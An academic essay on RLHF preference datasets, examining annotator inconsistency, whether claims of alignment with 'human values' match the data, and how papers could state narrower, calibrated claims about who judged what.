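| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
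| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The two aren't perfectly equivalent, since the first mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second mentions maximising "reactor power output", which might sound less like sabotage to someone who knows little about reactors. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Even so, a 15-point gap between the averages is large for two requests for much the same thing.

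### Missing preferences or noisy measurements

Inconsistent ratings alone can't show that someone has no preference, because a person with a firm view may still click carelessly, and two ratings can't distinguish that person from someone who is guessing. The distribution of differences across many people is more informative. On the app request, 22% of people gave two ratings more than 30 points apart, while 63% gave ratings within 15 points of each other. If the differences came from ordinary random error, following a bell curve with the same 22% beyond 30 points, only about 46% would be within 15 points. This suggests that most people answered fairly steadily and a minority changed their ratings widely, whether from inattention, from reading the two versions differently or from having no view.

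For a reward model, it matters more whether the errors cancel out. On the app request, the ratings swung in both directions and the averages barely moved, so with enough annotators the pooled result would be sound even if many individual ratings were not. On the reactor request, the wording moved the average, and collecting more ratings would measure that shift more precisely without removing it.

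Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is biased in this second way. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, though both figures need qualification.

The more consistent half of the annotators saw more harm than the less consistent half, a difference of 13.2 points. Dropping the less consistent half would change the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

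To get the 18.6% figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators, took their majority verdict and compared it with the whole group's verdict. Using only consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only inconsistent ones changed it on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 requests, or all 28 out of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some requests are close calls, so some verdicts would change with any subset of annotators. The researchers didn't test a random half of the annotators, which would have shown how many.

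Their measure of inconsistency is also indirect. It compares the spread of an annotator's ratings for at least five requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of random sets of the same person's ratings. It doesn't compare answers to the same question. Suppose one annotator rates five requests about animal cruelty between 95 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how graphic they are. The second annotator may count as more inconsistent despite grading the requests more carefully. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who rates everything on a theme as very harmful will have little spread within it.

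Besides removing noise, filtering by this measure would therefore give more weight to people who see more harm, which would change whose preferences the data represent. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't avoid it by recruiting people with different traits.

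Given this evidence, researchers can't treat every rating as a preference, let alone a value. On contested or technical questions, even describing the data as "these annotators' preferences" may be an overstatement, and "these annotators' answers" would be safer. The evidence applies less strongly to most RLHF data, which consist of choices between two replies. How someone uses a slider can't distort such a choice, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They used PRISM and PluriHarms because annotators in more widely used datasets rarely judge the same output twice. Without repeated judgments, nobody can tell how many of the choices in those datasets would have been the same on another day.

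## Is it wrong to say human values? Arguments on both sides

Annotators' answers to contested questions are weak evidence even of their own preferences, so describing those answers as "human values" can look like a clear mistake. But researchers who use the phrase have some good defences, and some common criticisms of it are overstated.

### The phrase as a goal

Researchers often use "human values" to describe what their field is working towards. A biologist may begin a paper on a yeast enzyme by mentioning cancer, and readers don't take this as a claim that the paper offers a cure. Ghafouri and colleagues' opening line about RLHF can be read this way.

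This defence works if the sentence is about an aim and the research brings that aim closer. The wording usually shows whether the sentence is about an aim. A paper on "methods for aligning models with human values" describes an aim, but Bai and colleagues describe a result when they write in a heading that alignment with human values "has many benefits". Showing that the research brings the aim closer takes more evidence, because better predictions of contractors' choices are progress only if the same approach would also work with a wider range of people and on harder questions.

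Smart and colleagues cite Arvan (2024), who argues that nobody can reliably align a language model with human values. One of his reasons is that people persistently disagree about morality. Another is that any finite set of observations of a model fits infinitely many ways it might later go wrong. The same reasoning would rule out trusting any bridge, because a bridge's safety record is also compatible with infinitely many future collapses, yet engineers have good grounds for trusting some bridges more than others. Moral disagreement is a more serious problem, but mainly for the idea of one set of values for everyone.

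### Testing a method with any judgments

Bai and colleagues can also reply that they were studying "technical alignment", the training techniques themselves, and didn't need the right values. Researchers can test a method that learns from judgments using almost any consistent set of judgments, and replace them later with better ones. The simulated backflip of 2017 was a test of this kind.

Leike and colleagues (2018) claim that their approach suits any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. Experiments with feedback from different people could test this. Burns and colleagues (2023) set a lower standard, asking only that a superhuman AI researcher "avoids egregiously catastrophic outcomes" (quoted in Smart and colleagues). A model could meet that standard and still have poor judgment about much else.

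The technical defence works only if the judgments are consistent enough to learn from and success with one set of judgments predicts success with another. HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, so it only partly meets the first condition.

There is reason to doubt that enough feedback will accommodate every ethical outlook. Pooling everyone's choices is fine for a backflip, because people hardly disagree about what one looks like, but it hides real disagreements however many comparisons there are. To avoid this, the feedback would have to come from one person, or developers would have to keep track of who gave it. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) for a more general version of this point, that the technical and ethical sides of alignment are intertwined.

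Even where the technical defence succeeds, it doesn't justify the term "human values". If any consistent judgments would have worked, the experiment provides evidence about the method but not about what anyone values.

### Judgments that most people share

A defender of the phrase "human values" could say that Anthropic's 30 or so regular workers were enough to establish basic values, because a small sample matters less if nearly everyone agrees. If one person in ten preferred a racist insult to a polite refusal, thirty people drawn at random would all prefer the refusal only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A unanimous verdict from thirty people would therefore be fairly strong evidence of wide agreement.

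Psychology gives this defence some support. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which some alignment papers use, proposes a fixed set of value categories that people in every culture recognise and that change little during adult life. PRISM's participants also largely agreed that factual answers matter.

But in Schwartz's theory these values can conflict, and people settle the conflicts by ranking the values. Arzberger and colleagues argue that the rankings differ between cultures and individuals, as do people's ideas of what each value means. Many comparisons in a preference dataset require a choice between values, such as helping a user and avoiding harm to someone else. A reward model therefore has to learn the rankings too, and people are most likely to differ on those.

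Smart and colleagues criticise Schwartz's theory for a different reason. They call it "ultimately monistic", meaning it reduces all value to one thing, because it resolves conflicts between values through a hierarchy. This seems wrong, since someone who puts honesty above loyalty still has two values. Their stronger objection is that fieldwork by anthropologists shows people's values to be more complex and more dependent on circumstances.

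Good evidence for shared judgments would come from asking random samples of people in several countries to judge the same pairs of replies, then reporting how often they agreed on each pair. A developer could then say which parts of a dataset rest on near-universal judgments. HH-RLHF can't provide this evidence because its workers were not a random sample. Its workers and researchers also agreed 63% of the time. They should have agreed much more often if most comparisons needed only judgments that everyone shares, unless the workers were careless or the replies were about equally good.

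### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Many critics start from the difference between what people choose and what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), whose work Smart and colleagues use as a starting point, call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist". They attribute three assumptions to it:

- Preferences represent human values adequately.
- Being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible.
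- Fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

They would prefer models of how people weigh and act on their values with limited time and knowledge, and of whether a person ought to have a given preference.

According to Arzberger and colleagues, Gabriel argues that AI systems should follow values, not just people's intentions or objectives. Values are a society's shared ideals of good and bad, so a system that follows them is less likely to serve malicious ends. For example, a system that followed intentions alone would help someone who asked for help stalking a former partner.

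A defender can answer that annotators don't simply reward whatever the user wants. Anthropic told its workers, for example, that the AI should refuse highly inappropriate requests, so their labels reflect a standard that can override a user's wishes. This is a fair answer to Gabriel's worry about malice. But the standard is then partly Anthropic's, and a claim about people in general would still need evidence that they share it.

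Smart and colleagues also draw on the anthropologist David Graeber, who separates several meanings of "value". In sociology, values are ideas about what is ultimately good or proper in human life. In economics, value is how much people want something, measured by what they would give up for it. An annotator's choice between two replies may fit neither meaning, because it need not involve any idea of a good life and the annotator gives up nothing by making it.

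Critics of the phrase "human values" overstate their case when they say that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how much a person wants them, can give any weight to the welfare of others. If an annotator ranks a reply lower because it might hurt a stranger, that preference has moral content. So choices can be evidence of values, although the label alone doesn't show whether the annotator was thinking of the stranger or just disliked the tone.

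### What annotators can't see

Arzberger and colleagues draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what they know. They argue that values take on a definite meaning only in a situation, which they define as a user, an AI and the circumstances around them. What counts as hate speech is one of their examples. Some people would call "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" hate speech, while others would call it a political opinion. People who agree on what hate speech is may still disagree about how much of it to tolerate for the sake of free speech.

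The right way to act on a value also depends on the situation. Suppose fairness means doing the best one can for the people who are worst off. A lender should then take particular care not to approve loans that people can't repay, because the debt could make their position worse. A hospital should take particular care not to rule out an illness that a patient has. The lender needs to avoid false positives and the hospital false negatives, so a general instruction to "be fair" doesn't settle which mistake to avoid. An annotator usually knows little about who is making a request or what will happen next.

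One reply is that a reward model receives the request as well as the answer, so it can learn to treat lenders and hospitals differently if the requests mention the setting and the annotators understand why it matters. Arzberger and colleagues don't think every situation needs separate treatment either, because they expect factors such as culture and age to account for many of the differences. Their objection is strongest when the request omits the relevant facts. For these cases, they propose recording annotators' and users' values in particular situations, writing instructions that allow for several values, and letting systems adapt to the people using them.

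Their own position also relies on a general standard. They say that situated values still need a moral basis, and their example is act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that creates the most happiness for the greatest number. Few moral standards are more universal. If such a standard is acceptable, their argument counts against applying human values without local knowledge, but not against the idea that human values exist.

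### Vague words that pull against each other

Anthropic defines "aligned with human values" as helpful, honest and harmless. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues argue that these words are too vague to serve as a definition and can conflict. For example, one of the principles in *Constitutional AI* refers to a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person", but the wise reply and the polite one can differ when a friend needs to hear an unwelcome truth. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that choosing the less harmful of two replies tolerates harm, since both may be harmful.

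Askell and colleagues admitted much of this in 2021, when they proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as criteria. They called the criteria "at least somewhat subjective" and wrote that anyone who deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. They also recognised that an action can help one person and harm another.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can be values even though they are vague and sometimes conflict. "Fair" and "kind" are vague too, but people apply them confidently to clear cases. Doctors often have to choose between helping and avoiding harm, and goals that never conflicted would be less like human values. The vagueness causes problems in hard cases, where whoever writes the instructions or picks the reply has to decide what the words mean and which value comes first, and calling them "human values" hides that decision.

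Critics disagree about the remedy. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues fault Bai and colleagues for leaving so much interpretation to workers and want developers to commit to clear guidelines on acceptable behaviour. Arzberger and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully define a value before the situation arises, so a long rulebook would probably worry them.

### When a sample is too narrow

Critics often complain that annotators are few and unrepresentative. Coyne's three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) help show when this matters. Coyne divides evidence into evidence about facts and evidence about what a community believes or prefers. Each role calls for different annotators, and disagreement among annotators means something different in each role.

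| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests | When the sample is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Errors or unclear guidelines | When it misses what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Errors or a hard question | When nobody in it would notice a certain mistake or harm |
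| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Real differences of opinion | When it leaves out part of the community |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative group whose decisions the designers accept | Real differences of opinion | When it doesn't represent the people it decides for |

The TL;DR annotators extended the researchers' judgment. For that role, Coyne considers worries about representation "simply misplaced", and even expects annotators to resemble the designers. But if someone cited the same data to show what Reddit users want from a summary, the annotators would be a poor sample of that community, since nobody chose them to represent it.

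HH-RLHF is harder to classify. Coyne counts it as evidence, largely because Bai and colleagues didn't screen workers for agreement. But he also sees a conflict in the design, because discussing hard cases with workers on Slack mixed the researchers' judgment into the evidence.

It is less clear what the workers' judgments were evidence of. If the aim was to learn whether a reply would cause harm, thirty thoughtful people might do well, provided some of them could recognise harms that others miss. If it was to learn what people in general consider harmful, thirty or so Americans chosen for their writing were far too narrow a group. Anthropic's instruction to interpret the words "as they see fit" suits either aim, but a heading about "human values" needs evidence of what people in general consider harmful.

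Neither group had authority. The researchers in both projects decided how to use the labels and never agreed to be bound by them.

Coyne thinks different subjects call for different roles. Developers may reasonably decide whether their product sounds excited or neutral. Whether a medicine's dosage is correct is a question of fact, and whether a word from a song is offensive depends on what a community thinks. He favours giving a representative group authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A single label for "better" mixes these kinds of judgment, so he recommends collecting them separately, though he leaves open how much weight each should get in the final model.

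Coyne also argues that the wrong description could do harm. If a company says the public's values shaped its model, but its own staff set the standard, some of the blame for a bad answer may seem to shift from the company to the public. He compares this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work on information technology. He presents it as a risk and gives no example of it happening.

### Did a claim about values win over the European Parliament?

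Smart and colleagues give a real case in which a claim about values had practical effects. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions about its historical archives. According to Smart and colleagues, it chose them based on Anthropic's claim that Constitutional AI is "value-aligned". They add that such claims have been enough for governments to accept the models as legally compliant.

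Their source is *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation. They credit it to Kris Shrishak, a co-author of their own paper, who obtained internal documents through a formal request to the Parliament. In these documents, officials wrote that the model follows an "AI Constitutional approach", which "ensures" that its answers respect the values in the United Nations' declaration of human rights. The officials also cited this approach as protection against the improper processing of personal data.

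These passages are good evidence that officials relied on a claim about values when they considered risks. The officials also inferred more from the claim than it supported. Anthropic had drawn some of its published principles from the UN declaration, but training a model on a principle doesn't ensure that every answer respects it.

The documents Shrishak quotes don't include the Parliament's reason for choosing Claude. His account suggests that the reason may have been price, language skills or convenience, though it could also have been Anthropic's reputation for safety. The Parliament had no contract with Anthropic. It was using Amazon's cloud services through a European Commission contract and picked from the models on Amazon's marketplace. Its staff tested Claude and Amazon's own model, Titan, on thirty questions in French, and said they had also used ChatGPT 3.5. Shrishak reports that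 Claude made a basic factual error and that Titan did no better.

Other accounts don't settle whether Constitutional AI persuaded the Parliament to use Claude. Euronews (2024) reported that Anthropic announced the collaboration in October 2024. In its promotional account, *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, Anthropic lists Constitutional AI among the tool's main features and says it ensures "trustworthy and controlled use". This shows only that Anthropic used the idea as a selling point.

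In *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (2025), Ludovic Delépine, who works for the European Parliament in Luxembourg, explains how the tool finds and summarises documents. He says its language model "is constitutional AI", but not why the Parliament chose it. On its archives website, the Parliament says it wants to "democratise the knowledge" of its history. Users asked the tool 7,865 questions in everyday language in 2024, according to the archives' annual report, *2024 Jahresbericht*. Neither the aim nor the number of questions explains why the tool runs on Claude.

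The claim about legal compliance is also too broad. Shrishak complains that officials checked the model against Anthropic's approach instead of European data protection law and the AI Act, and that they carried out no data protection impact assessment. If he is right, a claim about values may have replaced a legal check in one institution. That would be serious, but it wouldn't show that governments in general accept such claims as proof of compliance. The Parliament's selection criteria, or its staff's notes comparing the models, could show whether the claim affected the choice of Claude.

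## What a claim that matches its data would say

The HH-RLHF paper makes a much more careful claim in its discussion of calibration than in its heading about "human values". A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. If its scores imply a 73% chance that a worker will pick one reply over another, workers should pick it about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, while those trained on the full mixture were slightly underconfident. They therefore expect users to prefer a language model trained with these reward models to a reference model at a predictable rate, "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". The replies' scores must also stay within the tested range, because the reward models became unreliable when training pushed scores much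 higher.

Readers can act on a claim like this. A company whose customers are American office workers could compare them with Anthropic's workers and decide that the match is close enough. A company with customers in Indonesia would have good reason to run its own test. Bai and colleagues never showed that users resemble their workers, but they wouldn't need to show this to make a conditional claim.

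However, a condition helps only when readers know enough about the annotators to judge whether it holds. A developer could write of almost any dataset that the model reflects human preferences if the annotators represent humanity, which tells readers little by itself. Bai and colleagues surveyed their workers, explained how they hired them and printed the instructions, so readers can check at least part of their condition.

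### The parts of a calibrated claim

A calibrated claim is as broad as its evidence supports, and it states which people, task and criterion it covers. The four inferences show what information such a claim needs to include.

| Inference | What to report |
|---|---|
| From the model to its labels | How often judges agreed, and how well the model predicted choices it had not seen |
| From these annotators to people at large | Who judged, how many there were and how the developers chose them |
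| From this task to other conduct | Which prompts and outputs they judged, and how far beyond these anyone tested the result |
| From choices to values | What the developers told the annotators, and by what criterion the annotators chose |

Coyne lists similar decisions that developers make when they collect feedback, and adds aggregation, or how they combine several people's judgments of the same item. Aggregation affects what an agreement rate means, so a reader needs to know which kind of label a figure describes. In the TL;DR project, for example, the majority choice of three annotators matched the researchers' choices more often than a single annotator's choice did. The annotators' role also matters, because high agreement is not a sign of quality when they represent people who may really differ.

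For the TL;DR dataset, nearly all of this fits into about 70 words:

> OpenAI's researchers trained about 80 contractors to judge summaries by the researchers' own standard. The contractors then chose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, usually one about relationships. They agreed with the researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72%. The larger reward model predicted their choices about 70% of the time for Reddit posts and 66.5% for news articles.

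### Four broad sentences, rewritten

The first three claims in the table below come from papers. Bai and colleagues made the ones about TL;DR and HH-RLHF, and the UltraFeedback paper makes the one about its chat model. The PRISM claim is invented, because the PRISM paper warns against overstating the dataset's diversity.

| Dataset | Original claim | Supported claim | Evidence that would support the original |
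|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | The data are "relevant to aligning AI with human values" | The data show which short summaries of Reddit posts OpenAI's researchers would probably consider better | Samples of the public judging by their own standards, with consistent answers on a second occasion, and tests on tasks other than summarizing |
| HH-RLHF | "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance" | Training on choices about help and harm, mostly by a few dozen US-based workers, did not lower the two largest models' average scores on language tests | Random samples in many countries judging the same replies, and evidence that their choices reflect lasting standards |
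| UltraFeedback | The chat model is "well-aligned with human values" | After training on GPT-4's scores, the model did better on questions about toxicity, ethics and misconceptions, with GPT-4 as the judge | Representative groups of people judging the same answers, and evidence that their judgments reflect lasting standards |
| PRISM | The ratings show what people in 75 countries want from AI | About 1,400 people, nearly half of them living in the United States or Britain, rated chat replies, almost all in English, by their own standards | Random samples in each country, in local languages, and tasks other than chat |

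The HH-RLHF heading is also too broad because it doesn't mention model size. The first point under it is that smaller models have "severe 'alignment taxes'", meaning they do worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Only the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters avoided this. The heading could therefore mislead a developer with a small model about performance as well as values.

Correcting UltraFeedback's claim mostly means naming the judge. The gap between its claim and its data is also the cheapest of the four to narrow, since researchers could have a few hundred people judge the same answers. Evidence for an unqualified claim about "human values" would cost far more to collect, and it might show that people disagree.

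### Choosing a name for the model

A model's name can also suggest a broad claim before a paper reports any results. Anthropic called its scoring model a "preference model", which suggests that it represents what somebody prefers. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues chose "reward model" because it describes the model's use as a target for optimization "rather than an accurate representation of human values". "Reward model" still fits when the labels come from GPT-4 or a sentiment classifier.

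A more accurate name, such as "reward model", is not enough to make a claim match its data. Several papers use that name and then describe the model's scores as reflecting human values. The name also leaves out whose choices the model predicts, which a few more words could specify, as in "a reward model of contractors' choices".

### Why "may" doesn't fix the scope

Changing "this reward model captures human values" to "this reward model may capture human values" makes the claim less confident, but it is still about humans in general and their values. A claim that matches its data would be limited to the preferences in the dataset and the people who gave them. Similarly, a forecaster who has looked only at the sky over Paris should give a forecast for Paris, not say that it may rain across Europe.

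An experiment on how people read scientific conclusions complicates this a little. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each participant saw a third of them in the plain present tense, a third in the past tense and a third with a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

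| Change from the plain statement | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 |

Hedges make readers take a claim as somewhat narrower, but they don't show readers which people to leave out. The 0.3-point drop also came with a loss of credibility, whereas the past tense narrowed the claim slightly more without that loss. These averages include 100 sets of ratings from two AI models. Only a third of the hedged statements used "might", so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that word. Participants' comments suggest that many disliked "might", and one wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

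A specific claim about a reward model naturally uses the past tense, as in "the model predicted 70% of these contractors' choices between summaries." When nobody has tested anyone else, the past tense rightly suggests that the finding applies only to the people in the study, though some participants complained about this effect.

### Tools that already exist

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they often study a small group of students and report the result as a fact about people. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every research paper include a statement of the population to which its findings should apply, with reasons. Researchers already report where their participants came from in the methods section. In the new statement, they would add whom the participants are supposed to represent, and whether they have direct evidence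 for this or are relying on theory.

One of their worked examples concerns bridge players who overestimated how well they would do but remembered their past results accurately. In the sample statement, they expect the finding to extend to other games of skill in which people regularly face the same opponents, but possibly only to those that also involve luck. This is more useful than a general warning about limitations, because another researcher could test it on chess players.

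Simons, Shoda and Lindsay ask authors to cover participants, materials, procedures and the historical period. For preference data, the first three correspond to annotators, the texts they compared, and the instructions and interface. The period is easy to forget, but HH-RLHF's workers compared replies from language models that are now several years old. Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models predicted choices less accurately when both replies had high scores. A model trained to distinguish between poor replies may therefore be unreliable at choosing between good ones, so a calibrated claim should also include when the comparisons were made and which models produced the replies.

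The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has taken up this idea. Its *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* asks authors to discuss what their participants' nationality, status and culture might mean for the findings.

AI researchers have proposed two ways to document datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed a datasheet like those that come with electronic components. It answers a list of questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, and which uses suit it. In the same year, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe the annotators as well as the people who wrote or spoke the text. They also suggested a short version for papers that use the dataset, where descriptions of preference data most often go wrong. Better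 documentation alone wouldn't prevent these errors, since later papers misdescribed even the well-documented TL;DR and HH-RLHF datasets.

The first question on the checklist for papers submitted to NeurIPS is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the accompanying guidance, claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", and authors may mention an aspirational goal if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve it (NeurIPS, 2022). An opening sentence about the field's hope of aligning AI with human values would therefore pass, but a heading that presents this alignment as achieved would need evidence in the paper. NeurIPS's *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist* page had the same guidance in April 2026. The checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions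 to language technology conferences, is largely based on the NeurIPS one.

The checklist covers only part of the information needed for a calibrated claim. It has questions about the full instructions given to crowdworkers and about their pay, but not about who they were or how the researchers chose them. Authors fill it in themselves, and answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

NeurIPS (2026) goes further for its track on evaluations and datasets, where reviewers must check whether a paper introducing a dataset explains which claims the dataset supports in evaluations, under what assumptions and within what limits. Authors must also document known biases and intended uses in a standard file, and the organisers rejected submissions that clearly lacked one. But a paper that tests a new training method on HH-RLHF would normally go to the main track, where reviewers don't have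 these instructions.

### Do such tools change what authors write?

The best evidence comes from medicine, and its findings on statements of limitations are discouraging. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024) examined 533 articles from four leading journals. They counted an article as generalizing if at least one sentence extended its findings beyond the population studied, or recommended a treatment on that basis.

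Of the 335 articles that reported limits on how far their results applied, 175 (52%) generalized anyway. The figures imply that 110 of the other 198 (56%) did too. Articles that stated a limit in one part were therefore almost as likely to generalize in another as articles that stated none. Something similar happens in AI papers. InstructGPT's abstract, for example, leaves out the paper's disclaimer.

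Differences between journals were much larger. In *The Lancet*, 84% of articles generalized, compared with 19% in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid "overgeneralization", while *The Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results. Peters and colleagues think these guidelines may explain some of the gap, though the journals also differ in format, editors and authors. House style could also matter, because the researchers counted most past-tense claims as restricted. Still, the comparison suggests that a rule about the wording of conclusions may limit generalization more than a request for a limitations section does.

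The one relevant study of the NeurIPS checklist tested an AI assistant that helped authors fill it in, not the checklist itself. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare authors' answers with their papers before submission. Volunteers submitted 234 papers, and a follow-up survey received 78 responses. Over 70% of respondents said they would revise their paper or checklist answers, and 35 described specific changes.

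People who volunteer to use the assistant and then answer a survey are probably more willing than most to revise. Authors ran forty papers through the assistant twice and tended to write longer justifications the second time, but they could do that without changing the abstract. Goldberg and colleagues also found that invented justifications made the assistant more lenient, and they say they can't attribute changes in the papers to the assistant. Only one of the 15 questions was about claims, so the study offers little evidence that a checklist makes anyone narrow a claim.

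### What precision costs

A calibrated claim takes more words, and conference papers have little room for them. The template for NeurIPS (2026) limits the abstract to one paragraph and the paper to nine pages, but references, the checklist and technical appendices don't count towards the page limit, so most details can go in an appendix. The abstract needs perhaps a dozen words, such as "about 40 contractors, following our guidelines, chose between the answers". An abstract has room for that, though an author with five findings to report may prefer to use the space for those.

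Developers usually already know who judged the data and by what standard. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that a company and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and difficult cases, before collection starts. Their contract may stop the company from publishing the data, but a sentence describing the judges and their standard would disclose far less.

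Annotators' privacy is a more serious constraint. The survey of TL;DR annotators apparently included one person each from Serbia and Turkey, whom colleagues in the project's chat room might recognise. In their experiment on scientific conclusions, Peters and colleagues recorded demographic details only in broad categories and didn't report groups that might identify someone, such as those with fewer than ten people. Under a ten-person minimum, OpenAI couldn't have published a figure for any nationality in the TL;DR survey, since even the Americans numbered only about nine. Merging countries into regions would protect people but hide some of what readers need to know about such a small team. But privacy is no reason to withhold the team's size, the selection method or the instructions.

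Researchers can also claim too little. Bowman (2021) argued in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* that language researchers who react against exaggeration often make misleading statements about what the technology can't do. One of his main examples was citing the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. He warned that this damages researchers' credibility when they point out real harms, and leaves people less prepared for more capable systems.

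Critics of preference data could easily make the same mistake, for example by citing the refusals of a GPT-2 model trained on HH-RLHF as a fact about today's chatbots. Annotators who had no part in training InstructGPT preferred its answers about as often as the contractors who trained it did, so it would also be wrong to say that its results hold only for those contractors.

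## Why the broad claims persist

Authors can usually say who their judges were and what instructions they received in about a dozen words, yet many write "human values" instead. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Some are directly supported by papers on preference learning or reviews of them, some rest on measurements in other fields, and some are guesses. Showing that a condition exists, such as expensive data, is also much easier than showing that it leads anyone to make broader claims.

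### Words borrowed from the goal

AI researchers have long named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to build. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". He describes a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what the work was supposed to show. Mitchell (2021) quotes this passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of understanding.

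The same exercise works on Anthropic's "preference model". If its engineers had called it G0034, readers would have asked what it had to do with anyone's preferences, and they would have learned that it predicts which of two replies certain paid workers would pick.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a related habit they call suggestive definition, in which researchers coin a technical term whose everyday meaning carries connotations that nobody has argued for. In work on algorithmic fairness, for example, "opportunity" and "discrimination" came to stand for simple statistics about a model's predictions, which misled policymakers about how easy it is to build in fairness. Askell and colleagues' definition of "aligned with human values" as helpful, honest and harmless follows the same pattern. Bai and colleagues adopted this definition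 and then used the everyday phrase in a heading.

Qualifications can also disappear as a claim passes from paper to paper. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalization, a popular training technique. Its inventors suggested that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. A later paper described this shift as a "well-known" reason why deep networks are hard to train, although other research suggests that the explanation may be wrong. The citations that link "human values" to InstructGPT lost a qualification in much the same way.

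Some of the vocabulary came from earlier research programmes. Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF for language models partly to Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda on how "technical value alignment" might scale. The optimization methods came from control theory, where engineers can write down a goal, such as using the least energy, and check whether a machine has reached it. Lambert and colleagues warn that assumptions from these older settings can go unnoticed when the goal becomes what people prefer. The field took from economics the idea that choices reveal a person's goals. Smart and colleagues found that many papers on value alignment use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. An author who learned the subject from such papers may not notice when they move from one concept to another.

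An inherited goal can also make a small result sound larger. Mitchell discusses Hubert Dreyfus's "first-step fallacy", the belief that any improvement in a program is progress along a continuous path to AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Researchers who see every better reward model as progress towards human values have a reason to describe it in those terms. The monkey comparison can be unfair, though, because the 2017 work on backflips did lead to the methods behind InstructGPT.

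The history of these words is well documented, but it is harder to show whether they influenced any particular sentence. Ouyang and colleagues inherited the same vocabulary and still rejected "human values" as a description of their result.

### Datasets that authors don't need to read

A shared dataset lets researchers compare two algorithms without learning much about the labels, as long as both algorithms train on the same labels. Chehbouni and colleagues' survey of papers citing HH-RLHF showed that this convenient practice is common. Smart and colleagues describe Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" as dominant in their sample. They cite five papers that trained or tested models on HH-RLHF and five more that adopted the three words as a guiding principle.

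Readers tend to take a benchmark's name at face value. Mitchell lists tests called the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", on which programs had outscored human workers by 2021. Computers were "getting better than humans at reading", according to one headline, but the tests covered only narrow versions of these skills. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of another reading test, based on news articles, which found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Only 2% required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. The researchers had to read the questions to discover this, just as Chehbouni and colleagues had to read the "harmless" replies in HH-RLHF.

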